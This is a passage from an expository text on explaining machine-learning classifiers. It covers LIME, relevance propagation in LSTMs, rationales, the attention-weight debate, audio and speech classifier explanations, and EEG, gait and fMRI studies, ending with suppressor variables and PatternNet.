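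In another experiment, the workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each saw explanations for ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then repeated the task on each of the 10 retrained classifiers, and another five on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 final classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages. Each classifier took under 11 minutes of human work in total.

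The classifiers also improved more when the program chose posts whose explanations together covered as many of the important words as possible than when it chose posts at random. With this selection, people removed about 200 words per classifier, 174 of which were each removed by at least half of the workers. The experiment shows that non-experts can use LIME for this job, but not how much LIME helped, because no group removed words without explanations. A list of the most frequent words might have been enough for people to spot "Posting" and "Host".

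Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough to inspect directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review. LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words the models used. This is better evidence of faithfulness than an explanation that looks sensible, but the result may not hold for deep networks.

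### Relevance through the gates of a recurrent network

The classifiers so far look at single words or pairs. An LSTM, the recurrent network from the captioning case, reads a whole sentence in order, so in principle it can learn that "not" changes the meaning of "funny". At each word it updates its memory $c_t$ by

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content from the current word and $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ contain values between 0 and 1 that determine how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add.

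The usual rules of relevance propagation divide relevance among the terms of a sum, but they don't cover a product of two values that both depend on the input. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance to the content and none to the gate:

$$z_j=z_g\cdot z_s\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_g=0,\quad R_s=R_j$$

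Here $z_g$ is the gate and $z_s$ is the content it controls. For example, if the old memory is 2, the new content is 0.5, and both gates are 0.5, the two terms are 1 and 0.25. A relevance of 1.25 divides into 1 for the old memory and 0.25 for the new content. If the old memory's gate were 0.1, the terms would be 0.2 and 0.25, and the new content would receive more than half of the relevance. The gates therefore still affect the result through the size of each term.

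There was also a practical reason to give gates no relevance. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites work suggesting that relevance propagation performs poorly in LSTMs when the gates receive relevance. But a gate's value also depends on the words, so if "not" affects the prediction only by closing a gate, this rule assigns it no relevance.

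Arras and colleagues tested the rule on an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". It classified 46.3 per cent of the 2,210 test sentences correctly, and its accuracy was 82.9 per cent when distinguishing only positive from negative. For the class "very negative", gradient sensitivity gave high values to "thrilling", while relevance propagation marked the word as evidence against that class.

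Negation words received opposite signs depending on what followed them. When the class was "very negative", "n't" counted against it in "do n't waste your money", but "not" and "n't" counted towards it before words such as "funny" and "good". The linear word-count classifier could not make this distinction. These are selected examples, however, and the lists for the whole test set were less tidy. The ten words with the highest relevance for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall" and "screen".

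For the deletion test, Arras and colleagues removed up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. Deleting the words selected by relevance propagation again had the largest effect. On wrongly classified sentences, selecting words by gradient sensitivity again worked worse than selecting them at random, for the same reason as before.

### Rationales

All these methods explain a classifier after training. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the explanation into the model. One network, the generator, selects some of the words in the text, called the rationale. A second network, the encoder, makes the prediction from those words alone. The two networks learn together from the correct answers, without labels showing which words to select.

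If $z_t$ is 1 for a selected word and 0 for any other, training minimises the average over the generator's selections of

$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the encoder's error, with $x$ the text and $y$ the correct answer. The second penalises long rationales, and the third penalises switches between selected and unselected words, so that the rationale consists of phrases. In a text of six words, selecting words 2, 3 and 4 involves two switches, and selecting words 2, 4 and 6 involves five. With $\lambda_2=2\lambda_1$, as in the main experiment, the total penalties are $7\lambda_1$ and $13\lambda_1$. Lei and colleagues trained the generator with the same kind of reinforcement learning that was used for the bird explanations in the captioning case.

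They used 1.58 million beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. A beer that looks good often gets high marks for everything else, so they trained on subsets of reviews in which the ratings agreed less. People had labelled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspect it described. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. All the methods selected about 13 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the other two aspects in the table.

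| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Rationale generator | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The encoder predicted the ratings almost as well from a small share of the words as from the full review.

These percentages show that the generator found the right subject, which is easier than finding the reason for the rating. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that a generator can pick out a sentence about appearance by its typical vocabulary alone, and uses reviews of a single aspect as a harder test. The guarantee also has a gap, because the generator reads the whole review even though the encoder uses only the rationale. Nothing in the objective prevents the generator from selecting a comma in good reviews and a full stop in bad ones, which would let the encoder predict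 the rating from a meaningless rationale.

The beer reviews remained a standard test. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) reports similar precision for its own version of the method, though slightly worse for appearance. *MARE* (2024) extracts rationales for several aspects with one model.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights were a natural baseline for Lei and colleagues because many researchers already read them as explanations. In a text classifier, the weights apply to the LSTM's hidden states, one vector per word, instead of the cells of an image. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

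Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients, and with the change in the output after deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average correlations with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data set and class. The lowest came from 20 Newsgroups posts about baseball and hockey. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM caused the difference, because its hidden state at one word also contains information about the others.

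They then changed the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases. This can happen when hidden states would give similar scores on their own. If two hidden states would give scores of 3.0 and 3.1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce 3.01, and the reversed weights produce 3.09. Changing the weights did change the prediction for diabetic patients when the task was to detect diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words were decisive.

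In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, whereas the model calculates its weights from the text with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Finding such weights therefore does not prove that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

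Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test gave every word the same attention weight. On baseball and hockey posts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention barely helped on these posts, so it is not surprising that its weights did not explain the predictions, and they dropped both news data sets. For diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

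Next they trained complete models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as in the text-by-text search. To test whether the new weights were equally meaningful, they used them in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
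|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four data sets, so ordinary training does produce attention weights that partly reflect which words matter. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain a particular prediction. The imitating LSTM for full film reviews had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, but its weights were a poor guide for the simple network. A model can therefore classify well while its attention map misleads, and this can't be detected from the map alone.

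Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and advised caution about looking for a single faithful one. Later results also limit how far either side's findings generalise. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training models with different attention weights did not work for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention agreed better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of words, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the LSTM.

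### Large language models

The large language models of 2025 and 2026 are transformers with many layers of attention, so they no longer have a single attention map to examine. The AttnLRP rules from the horse case can pass relevance through these layers. But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own score to explain. A 300-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt would produce more than 600,000 attributions, far too many to highlight in the text. A user can instead ask the model for its reasons, but these need the same check as the written explanations in the captioning case. Here that means deleting the passage they mention and running the model again.

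## Spoken digits: explaining speech classifiers

A person can check a heatmap over a photograph by looking at the highlighted areas, or one over a text by reading the highlighted words. To draw a heatmap over sound, a program must first turn the sound into a picture or a row of numbers, and few people can recognise a spoken word in either.

The simplest form is the waveform, a list of air pressure readings called samples, taken thousands of times a second. The other common form is the spectrogram. A program cuts the waveform into short, overlapping segments and calculates how strongly each frequency is present in each one:

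$$X(f,t)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w_n\,x_{t+n}\,e^{-2\pi i f n}$$

Here $x$ is the waveform, $t$ is the start of the segment, $N$ is the number of samples in it, $w_n$ fades out the segment's ends and $f$ is the frequency in cycles per sample. The size of $X(f,t)$ sets the brightness of one cell in a grid, with time running across and frequency running up. $X(f,t)$ also has a phase, which records the timing of each wave within the segment. Classifiers usually ignore the phase, but turning a spectrogram back into sound requires it.

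The grid looks like a greyscale photograph, and a vision network can process it with few changes, but sounds don't behave in it as objects do in a photograph. A voice has a fundamental frequency, heard as its pitch, and harmonics at multiples of it. A voice at 120 hertz (cycles per second) appears as lines at 120, 240, 360 and so on, spread over much of the picture. Moving these lines up changes the pitch, whereas a dog moved up a photograph is still a dog. Two sounds at once also mix in the same cells, while an object in a photograph hides what is behind it. Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, add that spectrograms consist mainly of smooth gradients, without the outlines that matter so much in images.

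### The AudioMNIST recordings

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, made a simple test case for explaining audio classifiers. They recorded 60 people, 12 women and 48 men, saying each English digit from zero to nine 50 times, and released the 30,000 recordings as AudioMNIST, named after the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

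The researchers trained networks to identify the spoken digit and to tell whether the speaker was male or female. One network was a version of AlexNet that took a spectrogram of 227 by 227 cells. The other, AudioNet, took one second of the waveform as 8,000 samples and slid filters three samples wide along it. No speaker appeared in both the training and test recordings. For the male-female classification, the researchers used all 12 women and 12 randomly chosen men. The table shows the average accuracy and its standard deviation across the test groups.

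| Network | Input | Digit | Speaker's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Spectrogram | 95.82% ± 1.49 | 95.87% ± 2.85 |
| AudioNet | Waveform | 92.53% ± 2.04 | 91.74% ± 8.60 |

The large variation in the last cell came from a single speaker whom AudioNet consistently misclassified. Each test group for this task had only six speakers, so misclassifying one of them could lower accuracy by up to 17 percentage points.

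### Male and female voices

Becker and colleagues explained both networks with relevance propagation. For AlexNet, the same spectrogram of a woman saying "zero" gave different heatmaps for the two tasks, so the heatmaps were not just pictures of the input. The digit heatmaps differed between "zero" and "one", but the researchers found it hard to connect them to phonemes, the individual sounds that make up a word. The heatmaps for the speaker's sex were easier to interpret. Most of the relevance lay at low frequencies, suggesting that the network used the fundamental frequency and the harmonics just above it, which are known to differ between men's and women's voices.

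To test this, Becker and colleagues stretched the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by a factor of 1.5 and compressed the women's by a factor of 0.66. This would move a man's voice from 120 hertz to 180 and a woman's from 200 to 132. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent, so it named the opposite sex about 80 per cent of the time.

This test is more convincing than most removal tests. If stretching had only made the spectrograms strange, accuracy should have fallen towards 50 per cent, the level of guessing. It fell far below that, which means the altered recordings contained what the network normally uses as evidence for the other sex. But stretching the whole axis also moves the resonances of the throat and mouth, which tend to be higher in women. The test therefore confirms that the network relied on the position of the frequencies, but not that it relied on pitch in particular.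 Changing the pitch while leaving the resonances in place would separate the two effects.

### What the waveform heatmaps showed

AudioNet's heatmaps give one attribution for each of the 8,000 samples. In the example that Becker and colleagues examined closely, relevance fell mainly on the peaks and troughs of the wave, where samples are far from zero, and the silent padding received none. The basic rule they give always assigns zero relevance to a silent sample, just as gradient times input does to a black pixel, so the result for the padding is little evidence of how the network works, although they found it intuitively plausible. The rule also tends to give large samples more relevance.

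They therefore needed to show that the heatmap was more informative than loudness alone. They set 1 per cent of the samples to zero and measured AudioNet's accuracy on digits, which had been 92.53 per cent before this change.

| Samples set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 92% |
| Largest | 85% |
| Most relevant | 77% |

Relevance identified samples that mattered more than the largest ones. When AudioNet classified the speaker's sex, accuracy began to fall only after 60 per cent of the samples had been removed at random. Becker and colleagues suggested that AudioNet relies on the envelope, the overall shape of the waveform, which survives random gaps but not the loss of its peaks, but they left this for future work. Another possible cause is that AudioNet reacts to the click made by replacing a large sample with zero.

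The waveform heatmaps showed that the decision depended on a small part of the recording, but not which quality of the voice was responsible. A single sample lasts an eight-thousandth of a second, too short to hear by itself, and pitch and vowels exist only in the pattern of many samples. Only the spectrogram heatmaps suggested a specific property of the voice to alter.

### LIME for sound

Larger pieces of sound are easier to listen to. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) adapted LIME to sound by replacing superpixels with stretches of time, frequency bands or rectangular blocks of the spectrogram. They called the method SoundLIME, or SLIME, and applied it to programs that detect singing in music.

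Two of these programs were a decision tree, which was 71.4 per cent accurate, and a random forest, a vote among many trees, which reached 76.3 per cent. The single tree was hard to interpret, although such trees are supposed to be easy because anyone can follow their rules. Its rules set thresholds on coefficients that summarise the shape of the spectrum, and it is hard to say what such a threshold sounds like. SLIME divided each second of music into ten pieces, numbered 0 to 9, and selected the three that most influenced the prediction. The table shows two excerpts with singing in only part of the second.

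| Pieces with singing | Chosen for the decision tree | Chosen for the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 6 to 9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

Both programs had correctly detected singing, but only two of the six pieces chosen for the tree contained any, about what a random choice would give. Five of the six chosen for the forest did. In other excerpts, the pieces chosen for the tree often contained a strong instrumental attack along with the voice. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the tree was untrustworthy and might be responding to instruments. That is a reasonable suspicion, but two excerpts from one song are little evidence for it. A direct test would be to run the tree on instrumental attacks without singing and count its false alarms.

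They also explained a convolutional network by dividing 1.6 seconds of spectrogram into 24 blocks and selecting three. On average, these three blocks contained 46.5 per cent of the points highlighted by a gradient-based heatmap, although they covered about an eighth of the area. The figure ranged from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent across excerpts. The heatmap came from a method related to guided backpropagation, so agreement with it is weak support for either method.

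Mishra and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs, which Ribeiro and colleagues had not done. With more random samples, repeated runs selected fewer different blocks. But at 10,000 samples an explanation took about five minutes on an ordinary laptop processor, so Mishra and colleagues settled on 1,000 as a compromise.

### Nothing sounds like nothing

SLIME must replace the parts it masks with something. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) compares five replacements, including zeros, average loudness and random noise, and shows that the choice changes the explanation.

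García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested how classifiers label the fillings themselves. They masked 1,100 clips completely and ran them through three classifiers that recognise 527 kinds of sound. When they filled the clips with zeros, one classifier gave "silence" a score of 0.608 and "music" 0.269. Filling each frequency with its average loudness over the clip produced a steady drone, for which "mains hum" usually scored highest on the same classifier. With random noise, the highest-scoring label was usually "white noise".

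They then masked parts of each clip and compared all 527 scores with a straight line from the scores of the fully masked clip to those of the original. Depending on the classifier and filling, 41 to 77 per cent of the change in the scores was at right angles to this line. LIME cannot detect such changes because it follows only one class at a time.

The filling doesn't cause all of this sideways change. Suppose a clip contains a dog and rain, with scores of 4 and 4, and that a perfectly neutral filling would give 0 and 0. Removing only the dog gives 0 and 4. The nearest point on the line between 4 and 4 and 0 and 0 is 2 and 2, so the sideways change is 2.83, or 71 per cent of the total change of 4, even though the filling introduced no error. A comparison of two versions of one classifier gives better evidence against the fillings. The version trained on spectrograms with blanked-out strips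 showed a much smaller sideways change than the other when most of a clip was replaced by zeros.

*audioLIME* (2020) separates a piece of music into its sources, such as voice and drums, and masks these instead of rectangles. The altered clips still sound like music, the stated aim of *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020). In tests on two programs that tag music, the selected parts alone reproduced the original tag more often than SLIME's did. The method depends on how well the sources are separated. If some of the voice leaks into the drum track, the explanation may attribute the voice's effect to the drums.

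### Turning a network's features into audio

Choi and colleagues wanted to hear what the units inside a network respond to. Their network classified four-second clips as ballad, dance or hip-hop with 75 per cent accuracy. They used deconvolution to trace a unit's response back to the spectrogram, then combined the result with the phase of the original recording and converted it to sound. They called this auralisation. The table shows how much of the spectrogram a filter covered in each layer and how the researchers described some of the sounds.

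| Layer | Coverage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms by 86 Hz | Starts of notes |
| 2 | 162 ms by 151 Hz | Bass notes, fragments of melody |
| 3 | 302 ms by 280 Hz | Kick drum, starts of voice and piano notes |
| 4 | 580 ms by 538 Hz | Harmonic textures |
| 5 | 1,137 ms by 1,270 Hz | Textures that combine rhythm and harmony |

The progression resembles the one from edges to objects in image networks, except that the last layers responded to textures and were hard to describe even after listening. Choi and colleagues used four pieces, only one of which was hip-hop. One unit in layer 5 was silent for that track, and they thought it might help to identify hip-hop, though a single track is not enough to establish this.

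Some of the sounds' clarity may also come from the original recording rather than from what the units learned. Deconvolution can reproduce parts of its input whatever the network has learned, as the randomisation tests showed, and using the original phase adds more of the recording. The kick drum is still good evidence of selectivity, because the unit left out most of the other instruments.

In a further experiment that did not depend on anyone's description, Choi and colleagues synthesised 224 short signals that varied in instrument, chord and key, and compared the deconvolved responses. Changing the key had the least effect over the network as a whole, which is desirable in a genre classifier. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) trained separate networks to reconstruct spectrograms from the features of a singing detector, and found that the detector's deepest fully connected layer did not seem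 to preserve timing or harmonics.

### Explanations for the ear

Explanations of individual predictions can be made audible in a similar way. Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) turned Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps into filters that keep only the parts of a recording that contributed to the decision. Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues (2024), in *AudioMNIST*, the journal version of the spoken digits study, added audible heatmaps and a test with human participants. They concluded that people can interpret explanations of sound more easily by ear than by eye. This supports playing the explanation to the user, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

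Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a second network to choose which parts of a spectrogram to keep. If $X$ is the spectrogram, $M$ the mask, $f$ the classifier and $y$ its original prediction, training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,L\big(f(M\odot X),y\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,L\big(f((1-M)\odot X),y\big)+R(M)$$

where $L$ measures the classification error and $R$ favours small masks. The kept part should be enough for the prediction, and the rest should not be. The table shows results for a classifier of 50 environmental sounds, such as might occur in a street or a house, when it received only the kept part.

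| Method | Same prediction | Higher confidence than before |
|---|---|---|
| Listenable maps | 42% | 36.25% |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 8.50% |
| Integrated gradients | 13% | 0.25% |
| SHAP | 6% | 0% |

The comparison favours the new method, because it is trained directly for what the table measures, while a gradient map was not designed as a filter. Even so, the classifier's prediction changed for more than half of the explanations. A listener may therefore hear a dog in a clip that the classifier no longer labels as a dog. Paissan and colleagues also report that users preferred the new method's explanations on average, and that training the masks to sound more like the original recording made them somewhat less faithful.

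### Tests and hidden features since 2023

Checking explanations of sound classifiers is still difficult. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility* (2023) describes a test in which researchers altered parts of recordings and images to change the prediction, then looked for those parts in the explanations and often did not find them. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), researchers in most studies of sound still judge heatmaps by eye, although different methods often highlight different regions for the same model. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) reports that altering a single frequency is often enough to change a classifier's answer. A person could easily overlook such a narrow cue in a heatmap.

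Speech recognisers produce whole transcripts, so each piece of text needs its own explanation. *Listening with Attention* (2026) applies deletion and insertion tests to short frames of audio and measures transcript quality. It presents the results as supporting evidence rather than proof, and includes no user tests.

All these methods explain the output by parts of the input. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that most work on sound does the same and does not explain what the hidden units represent. Sparse autoencoders are one way to find out, and *AudioSAE* (2026) applies them to the speech models Whisper and HuBERT. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds features for phonemes, laughter, breaths and the speaker's gender in a model that generates speech. It also tests automatically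 written labels for the features on held-out examples. In the layer studied most closely, the labels of text features had an AUC of 0.921 and those of sound features 0.653, so a label such as "laughter" may be only a rough guide to what activates the feature.

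## Brain recordings and walking patterns: explaining classifiers of biomedical signals

Neuroscientists and movement scientists often train classifiers to learn about the body, and may have no further use for the classifiers themselves. If a network can predict from brain activity which hand a person is imagining moving, a heatmap might show where and when the brain represents that hand. Nobody can recognize a hand by looking at a voltage trace, so researchers compare these heatmaps with known physiology, such as which brain areas control movement. They learn nothing new from a heatmap that matches what is known, and a mismatch could be either a discovery or a mistake.

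### Imagined hand movements

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. A rhythm of about 10 hertz over the brain's motor areas weakens when a person moves a hand or imagines moving it, mostly on the side of the head opposite the hand. Brain-computer interfaces use this change to let people control a device by imagining movements. In *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*, Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016) applied relevance propagation to such recordings and say they were the first to do so.

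The researchers used data from ten people. Five had imagined moving the right hand or a foot, and the other five had imagined moving the left or right hand. For each trial, they kept only frequencies from 9 to 13 hertz and calculated the strength of the remaining signal 100 times a second over three seconds, at 118 electrodes in the first group and 58 in the second. This gave more than 17,000 inputs per trial, but each person had at most 224 training trials. The network was small, with 500 hidden units and two outputs.

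The standard method for this task, common spatial patterns (CSP), finds weighted sums of electrode signals whose power differs most between the two classes and passes the results to a linear classifier. The table shows the average accuracy for each group.

| Task | CSP | Network | Network trained on the other four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand or foot | 78.0% | 71.6% | 69.4% |
| Left or right hand | 86.4% | 78.2% | 81.4% |

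The network did worse than CSP for eight of the ten people, although Sturm and colleagues call the accuracies comparable in their abstract. For one person, the network was right only 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If a network has missed most of the signal, a scientist can't use its heatmaps to find where the signal is, even if they faithfully reflect what the network does.

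The detailed heatmaps came from a person for whom the network was 94 per cent accurate. They showed a relevance value for every electrode at every moment, and the relevance appeared over the expected motor areas. When averaged over all trials of a class, the heatmaps closely resembled the CSP patterns. In trials that the network got wrong or was unsure about, relevance also appeared at the back and front of the head, which Sturm and colleagues attributed to visual activity and eye movements.

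The main advance was explaining a single moment of a single trial, whereas CSP describes a whole class of trials at once. These individual explanations also have the least support, because the resemblance to CSP was shown only for averaged maps. The paper does not measure how often individual maps fell over the motor areas or what happened when the highlighted inputs were removed.

### Changing the strength of a rhythm

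Sturm and colleagues reduced the signal to one rhythm before giving it to the network. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues, 2017) instead trained convolutional networks on almost raw voltages, so the networks had to learn useful features themselves. One data set came from nine people imagining movements, and the other from 20 people who tapped the fingers of one hand, clenched their toes or rested.

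Over both data sets, a version of CSP that handles many frequency bands was 82.1 per cent accurate. A network with five convolutional layers did 1.9 percentage points better, a small but statistically significant gain. Unlike CSP, the network was not designed specifically to use the power in each frequency band.

To find out whether it did, Schirrmeister and colleagues changed the strength of each frequency in the recordings:

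1. They split each training trial into its frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. They added random noise to the amplitude of each frequency at each electrode and left the phases alone.
3. They converted the result back into voltages and recorded how much the score for each class changed.
4. They repeated this with 400 random changes and correlated the changes in amplitude with the changes in score.

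The scores depended most on three bands, at about 7 to 13, 13 to 31 and 71 to 91 hertz, all linked to movement in earlier research. In the highest band, a stronger rhythm over one side of the head raised the score for the opposite hand, as expected from physiology. These maps came from real movements, so they don't show what the network used for imagined ones.

The network's accuracy on the altered recordings always stayed above 99.5 per cent of its original value, which makes the result more trustworthy than one from covering large parts of a photograph with grey squares. However, the method can only test features that someone has thought of, and Schirrmeister and colleagues suggested using relevance propagation to look for unknown ones. *EEGNet* (2016) uses DeepLIFT, from the medical imaging case, to check single trials for noise and artifacts.

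### Recognising people by their walk

In *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to identify 57 healthy young adults by their walk. Each person walked ten metres barefoot 20 times in a single session. Two plates in the floor measured the force of each step in three directions, and ten infrared cameras tracked 62 markers on the body to measure joint angles. The classifiers received one stride from each walk, with every curve reduced to 101 points.

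Guessing would identify the right person less than 2 per cent of the time. The table shows how accurately people were identified from the forces and from the bending of the hip, knee and ankle. The last column shows how much the relevance of the force inputs varied over a person's 20 walks, compared with its typical size. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

| Classifier | Accuracy, forces | Accuracy, leg joints | Variation in relevance |
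|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer linear network | 95.4% | 91.5% | 4.31 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| Fully connected, 1,024 units per layer | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.63 |
| Convolutional network A | 99.1% | 92.0% | 0.30 |
| Convolutional network C3 | 99.2% | 97.0% | 0.35 |

A linear support vector machine was the most accurate classifier in the study by Horst and colleagues, although they emphasised the advantages of deep networks. Its explanations were as stable as those of the convolutional networks, and it withstood noise in the force data about as well as the best networks did. The deep networks' advantage was mainly over the one-layer network.

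Relevance usually fell on the stance phase, when the foot is on the ground, though which part of the phase varied from person to person. For one person it was highest at the end, in the extension of the ankle and the vertical force. For two others it was highest in the vertical force shortly after the foot landed. Another person was distinguished by how far the ankle bent while the foot was in the air. Most of the classifiers gave similar relevance to the left and right legs at corresponding moments, although they were trained without information about which measurements belonged together.

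Stability over 20 walks on one day is a fairly easy test. A slightly misplaced marker could distort a person's joint curves the same way in every walk and help identify that person. The force measurements do not have this problem, but they too came from one session. The noise test damaged inputs in random order, so it measured how robust the classifiers were rather than whether the heatmaps were right.

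Horst and colleagues hoped that clinicians could use these personal signatures to adapt treatment, and suggested that an unusual stance phase might be an early sign of trouble. The study can't show either, because all 57 people in it were healthy. A feature that distinguishes one person from the other 56 may just be part of how that person normally walks.

### Mental states in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. In *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (2018), Thomas and colleagues used a network called DeepLight to distinguish four mental states from fMRI data. Convolutional layers process each horizontal slice of the brain, and an LSTM then combines the slices. Relevance propagation handles the LSTM's gates in the same way as in the film review case.

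Thomas and colleagues explained only the scans that DeepLight had classified correctly, because they could not otherwise assume that it had learned a meaningful link between brain activity and mental state. This is sensible for locating brain activity, but it leaves out the misclassified scans, and in the EEG work the maps of mistakes had hinted at eye movements. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes how they checked the averaged maps against NeuroSynth, a database that links mental states to brain areas. That is a broader standard than a researcher's own expectations, but it still favors maps that agree with earlier studies.

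### Why a useful weight need not mark a signal

One of the scalp maps from Schirrmeister and colleagues showed that strengthening the 7 to 13 hertz rhythm on the right side of the head raised the score for the right hand, although movement normally weakens this rhythm. They warned that this describes the network and not the brain. The network might have been using the right side to remove noise that both sides shared.

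The warning came from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal $z$ plus noise $\eta$, and a second records only the same noise:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second electrode from the first, because $x_1-x_2=z$. The weights are therefore 1 and −1, and a map of their sizes makes the electrodes look equally important, although the second contains no signal. If the second electrode recorded the noise at half strength, its best weight would be −2, twice the size of the first electrode's, so the weights depend largely on the noise rather than on where the signal is.

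For a linear model, the plain rule of relevance propagation multiplies the weights by the inputs, but this does not help. In the next table, the signal stays at 1 and the noise varies.

| Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4, −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2, 3 |

The attributions always add up to the output, but they mostly follow the noise. In the last row, the electrode with no signal appears to be the evidence for it.

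Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Unlike the copyright tag in the horse photographs, it has no association with the answer, but it improves the prediction by helping to remove noise from another input. This may also explain the relevance that Sturm and colleagues found at the back of the head. Visual activity may have misled the network, or the network may have been subtracting it from the motor signal.

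Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into a pattern that shows where the signal appears in the data. For each input, the pattern is its covariance with the model's output $\hat y$, divided by the variance of the output:

$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}$$

In the example, $\hat y=z$. If the noise is unrelated to the signal, $x_1$ gets a value of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A third electrode that recorded the signal with its own noise would also get a value of 1, even though it is unnecessary for the prediction and has a weight of zero in the model.

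The weights and the pattern therefore have different uses. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where the brain activity originates, and the pattern is the better guide to that. An engineer who wants to know what happens if an electrode falls off needs the weights, because losing $x_2$ would ruin the prediction. Giving $x_2$ zero would be a mistake under the definition of faithfulness used for the other cases.

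### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended this idea to deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They argued that a method that gives the wrong answer for a linear model can't be trusted on a network with millions of parameters. They said that gradients, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation give wrong answers because they fail to separate the signal from the noise, or distractor, in examples like the one with two electrodes.

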